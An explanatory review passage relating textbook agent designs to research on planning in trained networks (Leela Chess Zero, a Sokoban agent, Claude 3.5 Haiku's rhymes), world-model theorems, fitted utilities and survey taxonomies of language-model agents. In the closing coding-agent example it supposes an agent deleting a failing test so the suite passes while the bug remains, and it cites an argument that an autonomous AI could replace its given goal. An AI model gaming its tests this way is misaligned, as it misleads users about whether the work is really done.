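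This resembles the compiled plans of the 1980s, since Stockfish did the searching in advance and training compressed the results into weights. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) likewise describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm. The transformer is still rated about 400 points below the Stockfish setting it learned from, so the compression was incomplete. But we can't tell from its ratings whether the network relies on a vast number of rules of thumb or does something like a search within its layers.

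### Moves that have not happened yet

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looks for planning in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a network with a search. The paper studies only the policy network, which takes a position and returns a probability for every legal move. This network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test what information it holds at a particular square.

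In one puzzle, White should move a knight to g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Nothing happens on h4 in the first move. If the network chose the knight move without using the later moves, its activations for h4 should affect that choice no more than those for most other squares.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles. They removed those that a weaker network could solve, because rules of thumb might be enough for them, and those that Leela's network got wrong. For each of the remaining 22,500, they changed the board slightly in a way that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed board.

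In layer 10, doing this to the square of the player's next move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing it to the most important of the other squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to about 37%. This comparison covers 61 squares, since it also leaves out the square of the first move and the square that differed between the boards.

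They also found that some of this information travels through an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a transformer. One head often carries it from the square of the later move to the square of the first. Deleting that connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than deleting the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe could also predict the player's next move, two half-moves ahead, with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

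These results are good evidence of look-ahead, but only in difficult positions that the network solves. Jenner and colleagues also followed just one line of play per puzzle, so they did not show that the network compares alternatives, as a search would. A later study by Cruz (2025), *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible sequences. How far it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

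Look-ahead doesn't guarantee a good move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would have chosen after each of its layers. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at a middle layer but not at the last. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and still found look-ahead, though the effects were somewhat smaller.

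Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. Yet in 97.0% of cases its estimate of the winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations to weaken its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The network can therefore find the right continuation and still play something else, whereas a handwritten goal-based program performs the first action of the plan it has found.

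### A planner in a box-pushing game

Leela's network learned from the results of a search, so it is perhaps less surprising that it picked up some look-ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the puzzle game Sokoban from rewards, with no planner to copy and no explicit world model. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

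Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence how it acts. An agent can meet this definition without a separate world model. The researchers guessed that the network would store two predictions for each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either prediction can also be "never".

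Their probes predicted both from only 32 activations per square, and did far better than probes that received the board itself. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels a short but impossible route appeared first, and then a longer one that worked replaced it.

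The network runs its three layers three times before each move. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves at the start, the 15 extra rounds of computation made the arrows more accurate. In versions of the network saved during training, the ability to solve more levels with extra time appeared at about the same stage as accurate arrows.

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that changed the network's plan. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or long path to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push one box along a short or long route. The network normally chose the short option. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and at the start of the long route they added a pattern pointing towards it. They counted an intervention as successful if the network then solved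 the level the long way. For comparison, they also tried patterns from probes with random weights.

| Layer changed | Player's path: real pattern | Player's path: random pattern | Box's route: real pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, and their results varied a lot between runs, but the real ones worked much better. The network evidently uses the predicted routes to choose its moves. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, mainly examples in which a better route replaced a bad one. The interventions also changed only the route. The network still pushed the boxes onto the targets, and nobody found a stored goal that could be replaced with another.

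Sokoban may also be an unusually favourable test case, because this network's activations have the same grid layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but left open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its basic training is to predict the next one. It could write a rhyming couplet by improvising until the end of the second line and then looking for a word that rhymes. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku writes couplets this way. In their example, the first line ends with "grab it" and the model continues, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

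The researchers divided the model's activations into features, patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts. The features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and they contributed to its choice of "like" in the middle of that line. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model chose a middle word that suited a different ending, "habit".

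The researchers then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning stage of 25 random poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases, and often rebuilt the whole line around it. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", the model had ended the next line with "night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

Researchers have since tried to reproduce this in models whose weights are public. *What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which the model represents the rhyme before it starts the second line, from backward planning, in which it chooses the words in between to lead up to that rhyme. It reports evidence of implicit planning across 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights.

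Other results are less favourable, especially for backward planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), inserting a new rhyme changed the ending in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion weights. The researchers then kept the words the models had written on the way to the new rhyme, removed the inserted features, and let the models finish the line. They returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the words in between had done little to prepare for the new one. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* found a simpler kind of preparation, in which a model about to write "accountant" writes "an" instead of "a". But on couplets, even large models seldom planned far ahead.

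*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested much smaller models than Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to about 2.6 billion weights, and did not find the plan at the line break. Changing features there had no effect on the rhyme in 8,640 composed lines, but the same changes worked when the model was about to write the rhyming word. The study suggests that planning may appear only above a certain size, or that small models may store a plan in a form its methods can't detect. It also notes that Anthropic found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems it examined.

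The disagreement depends partly on what counts as success. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes a place in the model where a probe can read the coming rhyme from a place where changing the activations redirects it, and a model may have the first without the second. There is fairly strong evidence that some larger models choose a rhyme early, but choosing the last word gives a model only something like a stored goal. It also needs to choose the words leading up to it, and there is little evidence that the open models do.

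### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, avoid the search for features altogether. They prove that an agent which is good enough at a wide range of goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, whatever its design. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can see the current state.
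- Every state can be reached from every other.
- The agent receives a goal as input and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- Its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. This holds for all goals with up to n subgoals in sequence, and n is called the goal depth.

The proof describes a way to extract the model by giving the agent carefully chosen goals. Suppose a taxi at the station can take a side road that leads directly to the hospital with probability 0.3 and otherwise sends it somewhere else. An investigator who doesn't know this probability can find it from the taxi's choices alone:

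1. Give the taxi a goal that it can satisfy in two ways. It can turn left first and then, in ten attempts at the side road, reach the hospital at most r times. Or it can turn right first and then reach the hospital more than r times in ten attempts.
2. Look only at the first turn, which shows which alternative the taxi is aiming for.
3. Repeat this with r = 0, 1, 2 and so on, until the taxi switches from right to left.
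4. Divide the value of r at the switch by ten to estimate the probability.

| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The switch at 3 gives an estimate of 0.3. If the agent is perfect, the true probability lies between about 0.26 and 0.36, and more attempts would narrow the range. The investigator can complete the model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result.

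An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. If p is the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.3, this gives the following limits:

| Failure rate δ | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

Making the goals 100 times deeper makes the maximum error roughly ten times smaller. Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible must contain a fairly accurate model if it maintains that performance on goals with 1,000 subgoals. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If the probability of an accident is 0.001, the maximum error for a perfect agent at depth 100 is about 0.0045, more than four times that probability, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent's model estimates accident risk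 accurately.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that look only one step ahead. Suppose an agent's only goal is for the next state to be the hospital. Its choice shows which action is more likely to get it there, but not how likely. It would choose the same action whether the chances were 0.3 and 0.2 or 0.9 and 0.8. If two actions have the same effects, an agent can always pick the first and still be optimal, whatever those effects are. Richens and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that an optimal one-step agent's choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

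They also tested the extraction on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about δ. The extracted model was still accurate on average, and its error fell at about the predicted rate as goal depth increased.

### What the theorem leaves open

The main objection is that a system can contain a model in this sense without planning. In the town with six places, a reflex taxi with rules for every destination has 30 driving rules, each of which names the next place to go. Whenever a rule sends the taxi straight to its destination, there must be a road between the two places, so anyone with the rules could redraw the map. Yet the program that follows these rules never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent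 uses it to plan.

The reachability assumption also excludes irreversible moves, which are much of what makes planning difficult. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner stays there for the rest of the level, and in chess, a captured piece doesn't come back. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a single level of Sokoban or a single game of chess, where the experimental evidence of planning is strongest.

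*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the other restrictions. It covers agents that can't see the full state and agents that choose at random, as long as δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that flips a coin between the two alternatives always does at least half as well as possible, since their chances add up to one, yet its choices reveal nothing. The paper also shows that simpler goals, each with only two alternatives, are enough.

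Cifuentes's proof shows that, after the first turn, an agent pursuing the test goals can move at random and still do as well as possible, because it has unlimited time and will eventually return to the right place. It needs to know the probability and do some arithmetic, but it doesn't need to find a route. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if delays carried a penalty. When states are hidden, the agent can also achieve a goal without knowing it, because the goals refer to the real states.

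These objections limit what the theorem implies without refuting it. It is still a strong reason to expect that any system able to pursue many long goals has world knowledge, but only a weak reason to expect that the system contains a planner.

### Do language models have a utility function?

A utility-based agent also needs a stored standard for comparing outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for one in language models by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitting a utility to each outcome. They report that more capable models have more coherent preferences, and argue that models develop value systems that nobody programmed.

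The fitting method assumes that an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average each time the model considers it. If μ is the average and σ² the variance, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have averages of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose A over B 84% of the time, B over C 84% of the time, and A over C 98% of the time. Occasional inconsistent choices are compatible with this, because the method treats them as noise around a single ranking.

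*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested that assumption. If the noise is the same for every outcome, a model that usually prefers A to B and B to C should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. All the models tested broke this rule significantly on every set of questions. No single ranking with such noise could explain the violations, but a mix of several rankings can. For example, if a model uses the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time each, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A in two-thirds of cases each, a cycle that would not show up in a single utility function.

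*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asked models for numerical judgments instead. If A is worth 10 dollars more than B, and B is worth 5 dollars more than C, then A should be worth 15 dollars more than C. The study concludes that the models' judgments aren't consistent in this way, even when averaged, which should remove most random variation.

A utility function that fits a model's answers may also have no effect on its other behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting for 28 combinations of model and subject area, and in every case the utilities predicted more than 85% of the choices not used in the fitting. The researchers then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked high or low. If the utilities worked as incentives,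 the models should have written better entries for the outcomes they preferred. The study reports a gap between the models' stated preferences and their performance, so predicting a model's stated choices well doesn't show that it will act to bring about what it prefers.

### Where this leaves reflex and goal-based agents

*Intelligent Agents* treats information as explicit partly because somebody can modify it. By that standard, the routes in the Sokoban network and the planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku are at least partly explicit. Replacing "Airport" with "Hospital" always redirects the goal-based taxi, while inserting a new rhyme redirected Claude in 70% of cases. For trained networks, the difference between reflex and goal-based agents is therefore a matter of degree, and researchers have to measure how close a particular network is to either design.

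Whether a network plans can also depend on the input. Leela's network looks ahead in some positions, and in others a preference for safe moves overrides the result, so calling the whole network a reflex agent or a planner would hide this difference. The training method does not settle the question either, since the Sokoban network was trained with a model-free method and still learned to predict routes and use them.

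Even so, none of these experiments found a complete textbook planner. The chess studies found predictions, but less evidence of how the network compares them. The Sokoban study also found routes that improved with more computation, but no separate goal that a designer could replace. The fitted utilities rank outcomes, but the experiments did not show that they guide the network's actions. Researchers who call a trained network "goal-based" should say which of these parts they have found and whether changing them affects what the network does.

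## How far do surveys of language-model agents still use these designs?

Some surveys of language-model agents still list the textbook designs, but mostly as background. When they compare agents or explain how developers build them, they usually look at memory, planning and tools, or at how much an agent does without supervision.

The works compared here date from December 2024 to October 2026. They are only a sample of the literature, so they can show how authors use the designs but not how many authors use them.

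Four of the papers list the designs. *AI Agents* (Krishnan, 2025) uses them to classify current systems, and *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) uses them in a history of agent research. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) includes them as background to an argument for human oversight. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (De Santana and Cortiz, 2026) also includes them as background, before testing agents on web tasks.

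Two surveys instead describe agents by their components: *A Survey of Large Language Model Agents for Question Answering* (Yue, 2025) and *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026). The table also includes two documents for policy-makers, the World Economic Forum's *Navigating the AI Frontier* (2024) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Work | Date | Do the designs appear? | What they are used for | Where language-model agents belong |
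|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | December 2024 | Yes, all four | Telling a history and classifying current systems | Utility-based agents |
| Krishnan | March 2025 | Yes, with learning and hierarchical agents added | Classifying current systems | A new category of their own |
| Yue | March 2025 | Not in the definition of an agent | – | Systems with memory, planning and thinking modules |
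| Botti | June 2025 | Yes, with learning agents as a fifth | Historical background | Intelligent agents in the established sense |
| Adewumi and colleagues | July 2025 | Yes, with learning agents as a fifth | Background | The list of classes doesn't mention them |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | January 2026 | Not in the history or the taxonomy | – | A third paradigm, after symbolic and reinforcement-learning agents |
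| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | February 2026 | Not in the description of agents | – | Models that pursue goals with tools |
| De Santana and Cortiz | October 2026 | Yes, with learning agents as a fifth | Background definitions | Often goal-based, overlapping with learning agents when they learn |

### What the designs contribute

Botti objects to "agentic AI" and "multiagentic AI" as buzzwords for intelligent agents and multi-agent systems, which researchers had studied for decades. After presenting the textbook designs and several other architectures, Botti asks whether agents built on GPT-4 are really new or might just be belief-desire-intention agents in which a language model makes some of the decisions.

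Botti concludes that language-model agents are still intelligent agents because they face the same four problems: acting without constant supervision, responding to changes, pursuing intermediate goals and communicating with other agents. This list comes from work by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings in 1995, so the conclusion does not depend on Russell and Norvig's designs.

The definition is also broad enough to include a thermostat, one of Botti's examples. Showing that a language-model agent meets it therefore doesn't show that methods developed for older agents will work on that agent. Botti's specific comparisons are more convincing. In many current systems, a "planner" model assigns subtasks to "executor" models, which resembles older work on hierarchical planning. Developers also struggle to connect agents from different frameworks, the problem that led an industry body called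 FIPA to start issuing communication standards in 1996. Botti accepts that language models add something important, because they can break an arbitrary instruction into steps, while a hand-coded belief-desire-intention agent can only choose from a fixed library of plans.

De Santana and Cortiz say that the designs are useful for framing the systems they compare. They tested three language models, three protocols and four software frameworks on 300 tasks from Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites. In their notation, a technology stack is

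TS = (LLM, AP, IF)

where LLM is the language model, AP the agent protocol and IF the implementation framework. None of these variables is an agent design, and a developer could build a reflex agent or a planner from the same stack. The experiment can therefore help a developer choose software, but it doesn't test whether one design works better than another.

Adewumi and colleagues base their argument on three levels of autonomy from a 1990 paper by Bernard Zeigler. A level 1 system achieves objectives that someone has set, a level 2 system adapts to changes in its environment, and a level 3 system develops its own objectives. They call an AI system fully autonomous if it is at level 3 without responsible human oversight. Their first argument against building one is that it might replace a goal people gave it with one that threatens humanity.

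These levels don't match the designs. A utility-based taxi with a fixed utility function may weigh speed against safety skillfully, but its designer still set its objectives. A learning agent can change its goals, but in the textbook it does so under a performance standard it must not change. So neither design implies that an agent develops its own objectives in the sense that worries Adewumi and colleagues.

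Krishnan's survey relies on the designs more than the other three papers do. For example, it classifies chatbots that react to keywords as simple reflex agents and trading systems as utility-based agents. It then adds hierarchical, embodied, conversational, collaborative and autonomous agents, followed by language-model agents as a new category.

The added categories describe where an agent acts ("embodied"), how it communicates ("conversational") and what it is made of ("language-model"). A customer-service agent could therefore be conversational, goal-based, hierarchical and built on a language model. Krishnan acknowledges that many practical systems combine several types. But if language-model agents are a separate category, the classification doesn't help readers tell which older design a particular one resembles.

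### Sorting agents by their components

Three works from 2023 helped establish the alternative. Lei Wang and colleagues described language-model agents by their profile, memory, planning and action modules. Zhiheng Xi and colleagues divided them into a brain, perception and action. Theodore Sumers and colleagues described them by their memory, possible actions and decision procedure, drawing on older theories of human and artificial cognition. Arunkumar and colleagues cite the surveys by Wang and Xi as broad overviews and present their own as a more detailed account of the engineering.

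Later surveys have changed the list to suit their subject. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Agent*, sort the research by how agents are built, how they collaborate and how they evolve. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) derives its categories from terms and design choices that recur in the papers it reviews: architecture, memory, perception, reasoning and planning, action space, workflow, and self-improvement. This suggests that components are popular as categories partly because the people who build agents already describe their systems that way.

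Describing agents by their components also separates systems that the textbook would group together. Suppose two coding agents are given the same kind of instruction. One searches through several possible solutions and keeps notes in a database, while the other tries a single solution and saves nothing when it finishes. Both may be "goal-based", but a developer choosing between them needs to know how they differ in search and memory.

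A list of components says less about how an agent chooses its actions. Arunkumar and colleagues describe the working cycle of a language-model agent in four steps:

O_t = Φ(S_t)

M_t = μ(M_{t−1}, O_t, Z_{t−1}, E_{t−1})

Z_t ~ P_θ(Z_t | M_t, O_t)

A_t ~ π_θ(A_t | Z_t, M_t)

S_t is the state of the environment at step t, and O_t is the part the agent observes. The function μ updates the memory M using the new observation, the previous reasoning Z and the feedback E from the last action. The language model, with weights θ, then writes new reasoning, and the agent chooses an action A based on it. The symbol "~" means that the system samples from the possibilities, so it may act differently in the same circumstances.

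The second line does the job of UPDATE-STATE in the model-based reflex agent, but it doesn't take a separate world model as input. The third line covers very different programs. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, Z can be a simple chain of thought or the result of a tree search over possible futures, so agents of both kinds have a "planning" component by this definition. An agent that searches through futures resembles the textbook's planners, but one that writes a sentence about the last error message and then repeats a familiar fix may be closer to a reflex agent with state.

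Arunkumar and colleagues also leave no clear place for a utility function. They describe the agent as operating within a POMDP, but they list only states, observations, memory, tools and a policy as parts of the agent system, without a reward. This list suits agents that receive their goal as text, but it omits the information that distinguishes a utility-based agent.

The survey's history also groups agents differently from the textbook, by where their knowledge comes from. It begins with symbolic agents, whose rules programmers wrote by hand, then moves to reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, and then to language-model agents, which are trained on large amounts of text. The source of an agent's knowledge doesn't determine its design, as the Sokoban network showed.

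### Official documents and the meaning of "agent"

The World Economic Forum's primer, written with the consulting firm Capgemini, explains all four designs to readers in business and government. Its examples include basic spam filters for simple reflex agents, robotic vacuum cleaners with maps for model-based ones, delivery-route planners for goal-based ones and self-driving systems for utility-based ones. It correctly separates an agent's design from its use by classifying chatbots with fixed replies as reflex agents and chatbots that plan a conversation to resolve a customer's problem as goal-based.

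The primer's executive summary describes today's more sophisticated agents as utility-based agents with memory, planning and tools. But the primer explains how these agents work in terms of components, with a "control centre" that directs information between the user's input, decision-making and planning, memory, tools and the effectors that carry out actions. None of these is a utility function, and an agent can have all of them without assigning a number to any outcome, so the label "utility-based" seems to mean little more than "advanced". *The rise of ‘AI agents’* (Whiting, 2024), the Forum's own article about the primer, describes the components but not the four designs.

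The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents as systems designed to pursue goals, which users often specify in ordinary language. In its description, a general-purpose model plans and reasons, and the agent has access to tools such as memory, a computer interface and web browsers. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt during tasks with several steps and uncertain results, and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight.

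Russell and Norvig count a simple reflex agent as an agent because it perceives and acts, but the Singapore definition excludes it because it can't make a plan. Planning, a central feature of the goal-based design, has become part of what the word "agent" means.

The August 2026 paper *ASTELD* narrows the word "agent" in a similar way. It defines an autonomous AI agent as software in which a language model keeps a persistent state, plans towards goals set by the user, calls external tools and can act without approval for every step. Chatbots without tools or persistent state don't qualify. Every agent that meets this definition has both the memory of the model-based design and the goals of the goal-based design, so neither feature can distinguish one such agent from another. This is probably another reason why current surveys distinguish agents by other features.

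Autonomy is one such difference. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale that runs from doing a single automated task to doing every task without oversight or control. It also presents a scale that labels only the fifth and highest level "agent", and notes that this differs from the historical definition, since most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

*ASTELD* uses another five-level scale and argues that the design of OpenClaw, a language-model agent, allows it to reach the fourth level, at which an agent breaks down a complex goal and carries out the whole task. Such a scale is useful for deciding how closely to supervise a system, but a system can change level without changing its design. For example, a coding agent becomes more autonomous if its user stops requiring it to ask permission before each command, but it can still choose commands in the same way.

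### How the retellings differ from the textbook

Botti, Adewumi and colleagues, and de Santana and Cortiz all present learning agents as a fifth type. So does IBM's *Types of AI agents*, which lists "5 main types". Adewumi and colleagues add that learning agents can handle complexities that goal-based and utility-based agents are not suited to.

Their own examples show the difficulty. Their example of a utility-based agent is a self-driving vehicle that saves fuel on the way to its destination, and their example of a learning agent is a self-driving vehicle with learning elements. The second vehicle could be the first with learning elements added, which would put it in both classes. It could equally be a reflex vehicle that learns its rules, which might handle less complexity than the fuel-saving vehicle.

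*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) follows a general rule for classifications. The categories within one dimension should be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, so that every item belongs to exactly one. The five agent types break this rule because learning is compatible with all the others. A goal-based agent that starts to learn can keep its goal, yet de Santana and Cortiz place language-model agents among the goal-based ones "when no learning is involved", as if learning could move an agent to another type. Treating learning as a second dimension solves the problem and gives eight combinations, since each of the four remaining designs can come with or without learning.

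IBM also says that the classes depend partly on an agent's level of intelligence, as do Adewumi and colleagues, and de Santana and Cortiz refer to a spectrum of sophistication. A blog post by the software company Red Hat, which mentions Krishnan's survey, ranks eight types by complexity. It adds a type below the simple reflex agent, the "functional agent", which only connects an AI system to other software.

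The textbook's slides also order the designs by generality, not intelligence. Few people would call the goal-based taxi, which plans routes between six places, more intelligent than the chess transformer, which uses no explicit search.

The most obvious mistake is in Krishnan's survey, which says that goal-based agents are "also known as rule-based agents". In the textbook, rules define the two reflex designs, and goal-based agents are the alternative to those designs.

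Krishnan probably took the phrase from AWS's *What are AI Agents?*, a page by Amazon's cloud-computing business. The survey cites a 2024 version of AWS's material throughout its account of the types, and the page had the same phrase in June 2026. Neither the survey nor the page explains it. The confusion may arise because each operator in a planner such as STRIPS has a condition, which makes it look like a rule. But an operator describes what an action would do, while a condition-action rule specifies when to do it.

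AWS and Krishnan share two other errors:

- They say that goal-based agents always choose the most efficient path. But an inefficient plan can satisfy a goal too, as the STRIPS plan with a needless climb onto a box did.
- They say that model-based reflex agents evaluate probable outcomes before they act. Krishnan attributes this to Russell and Norvig, but their model-based reflex agent uses its model only to track the present.

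AWS also illustrates utility-based agents with a search for the flight with the shortest travel time, regardless of price. A program can treat travel time as a utility, but the example involves no trade-off between aims. Krishnan gives a better example, a travel assistant that balances cost, time and comfort.

The World Economic Forum's primer describes the designs accurately but places them in a doubtful history. It presents an evolution from simple rule-based programs to sophisticated systems that can make complex decisions, and its figure spreads the designs along this path, from "deterministic" to "non-deterministic" technology. The primer defines deterministic agents as those that follow fixed rules, give the same output for the same input and can't learn, and non-deterministic agents as probabilistic ones that learn from data and adapt.

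These properties don't have to occur together as they do in the primer's figure. The vacuum cleaner that flips a coin when its square is clean acts randomly, but it is a simple reflex agent and never learns. A route planner with a fixed map can be goal-based and still return the same route every time. The chess transformer learned from billions of examples, but its program picks the highest-scoring move without any randomness.

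### One coding agent in several designs

Language-model agents are hard to classify, even for someone who knows the scheme. Suppose a user tells a coding agent, "The calendar rejects 29 February 2000. Fix this and make sure the tests pass." The agent follows the cycle that Sander and colleagues describe as typical. It receives a task, thinks by writing text, acts through a tool and observes the result, repeating as needed.

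| Step | Action | Result added to the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | 39 of 40 pass, and the test for 29 February 2000 fails |
| 2 | Open the file with the date rules | A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4 and not by 100 |
| 3 | Add "or if it is divisible by 400" | The file is saved |
| 4 | Run the tests again | 40 of 40 pass |
| 5 | Tell the user that the bug is fixed | – |

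The closest design depends on how much of the system counts as the agent program.

| What counts as the program | What it receives | What it keeps | Closest design |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call to the language model | The whole transcript | Nothing | Simple reflex agent |
| The model and the loop around it | The latest result | The transcript, including the instruction | Reflex agent with state, or goal-based agent |
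| The same, with a program that scores several solutions | The latest result | The transcript and a scoring rule | Utility-based agent, in part |
| Any of these, with a process that changes the weights or stored notes | Feedback on its work | Whatever it has learned | Learning agent |

A single call to the model is like a simple reflex agent. The model takes the transcript as input and produces the next action. It may do a lot of computation in between, and could even plan internally, but it keeps nothing for the next call. Its weights don't change between steps, so its only memory of earlier steps is the transcript.

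The loop adds the memory. Yue writes the update as

M ← M ‖ (A_t, O_t)

where M is the memory, A_t the action, O_t the observation, and ‖ means that the program appends one text to another. Yue explicitly compares this memory to the state of a conventional agent, and appending to the function that updates the state. The instruction or question is the first entry.

This update needs no world model, because it only records what happened. It never corrects earlier entries, so after step 3 the transcript contains both the old leap-year rule and the change to it, and the language model has to infer which is current. In the vacuum cleaner's memory, by contrast, a new entry for square A replaces the old one. Both kinds of memory can be out of date. If a colleague changes the file after step 3, the agent won't detect the change until it opens the file again or a test fails.

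A long task can also produce more text than the model can take in at once. Appending is then not enough, and the program has to summarise or discard some of the text, or store it and retrieve it later. Somebody therefore has to decide what the agent should remember, as the designer of UPDATE-STATE does.

The instruction looks like an explicit goal, and it is easy to modify, as the textbook requires. If the user asks for weeks to start on Monday instead, the same model with the same weights will open different code and make a different change. A reflex taxi can store a destination that is just as easy to change, so to be goal-based, the coding agent must also use predictions to choose its actions.

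We can't tell from the run whether it does. At step 3, the model may have predicted that the new condition would make the failing test pass, or it may have produced the usual correction for a well-known leap-year mistake it had seen many times in training. A written plan wouldn't prove much either, so finding out would require experiments like those on planning inside networks.

The agent also needs to predict less than a taxi does. It can make a change, run the tests and undo the change if they fail, so trying things out replaces some of the search that a planner would do in its model. This works because most edits to a file are reversible, but it would be a bad way to decide on an action that can't be undone, such as deleting a customer database with no backup.

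In the run above, the test results are observations, and "all tests pass" is part of the goal. If the program instead generated ten solutions, ran the tests on each and kept the one that passed the most, it would be choosing by a numerical score. That is closer to using a utility function, though the program would be scoring actual results rather than weighing predicted outcomes by their probability.

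A ranking model, which estimates how good a solution is, could bring the system closer still. Suppose it gives one solution a 90% chance of being correct and another 85%, but the first changes 400 lines of code and the second only one. A program that only wants the bug fixed picks the first. If its designer values a correct fix at 100 points and subtracts 0.1 for each changed line, the expected scores are

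0.90 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50

0.85 × 100 − 0.1 × 1 = 84.9

and the program picks the second. It now has a stored standard that weighs one aim against another, although the language model that wrote the solutions may be exactly the same as before.

The user wants the calendar to work, and the tests only approximate that standard. A coding agent can often edit the tests as well as the program. If it deleted the failing test at step 3, all 39 remaining tests would pass, but the calendar would still reject the date. The agent should not be able to change the tests, or any other performance standard used to judge it.

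The agent uses what it found at step 2 to make the right change at step 3, but this is ordinary use of memory. Arunkumar and colleagues classify examples and reasoning in the prompt as temporary learning and changes to the weights as permanent learning. In this broader sense, an agent that tries a bad fix, reads the error and does better on its second attempt has learned something, even if it doesn't keep what it learned after the transcript ends. If it saves a note about the mistake for its next task, as Reflexion and Voyager did in different ways, it comes closer to the textbook's learning agent without changing its weights.

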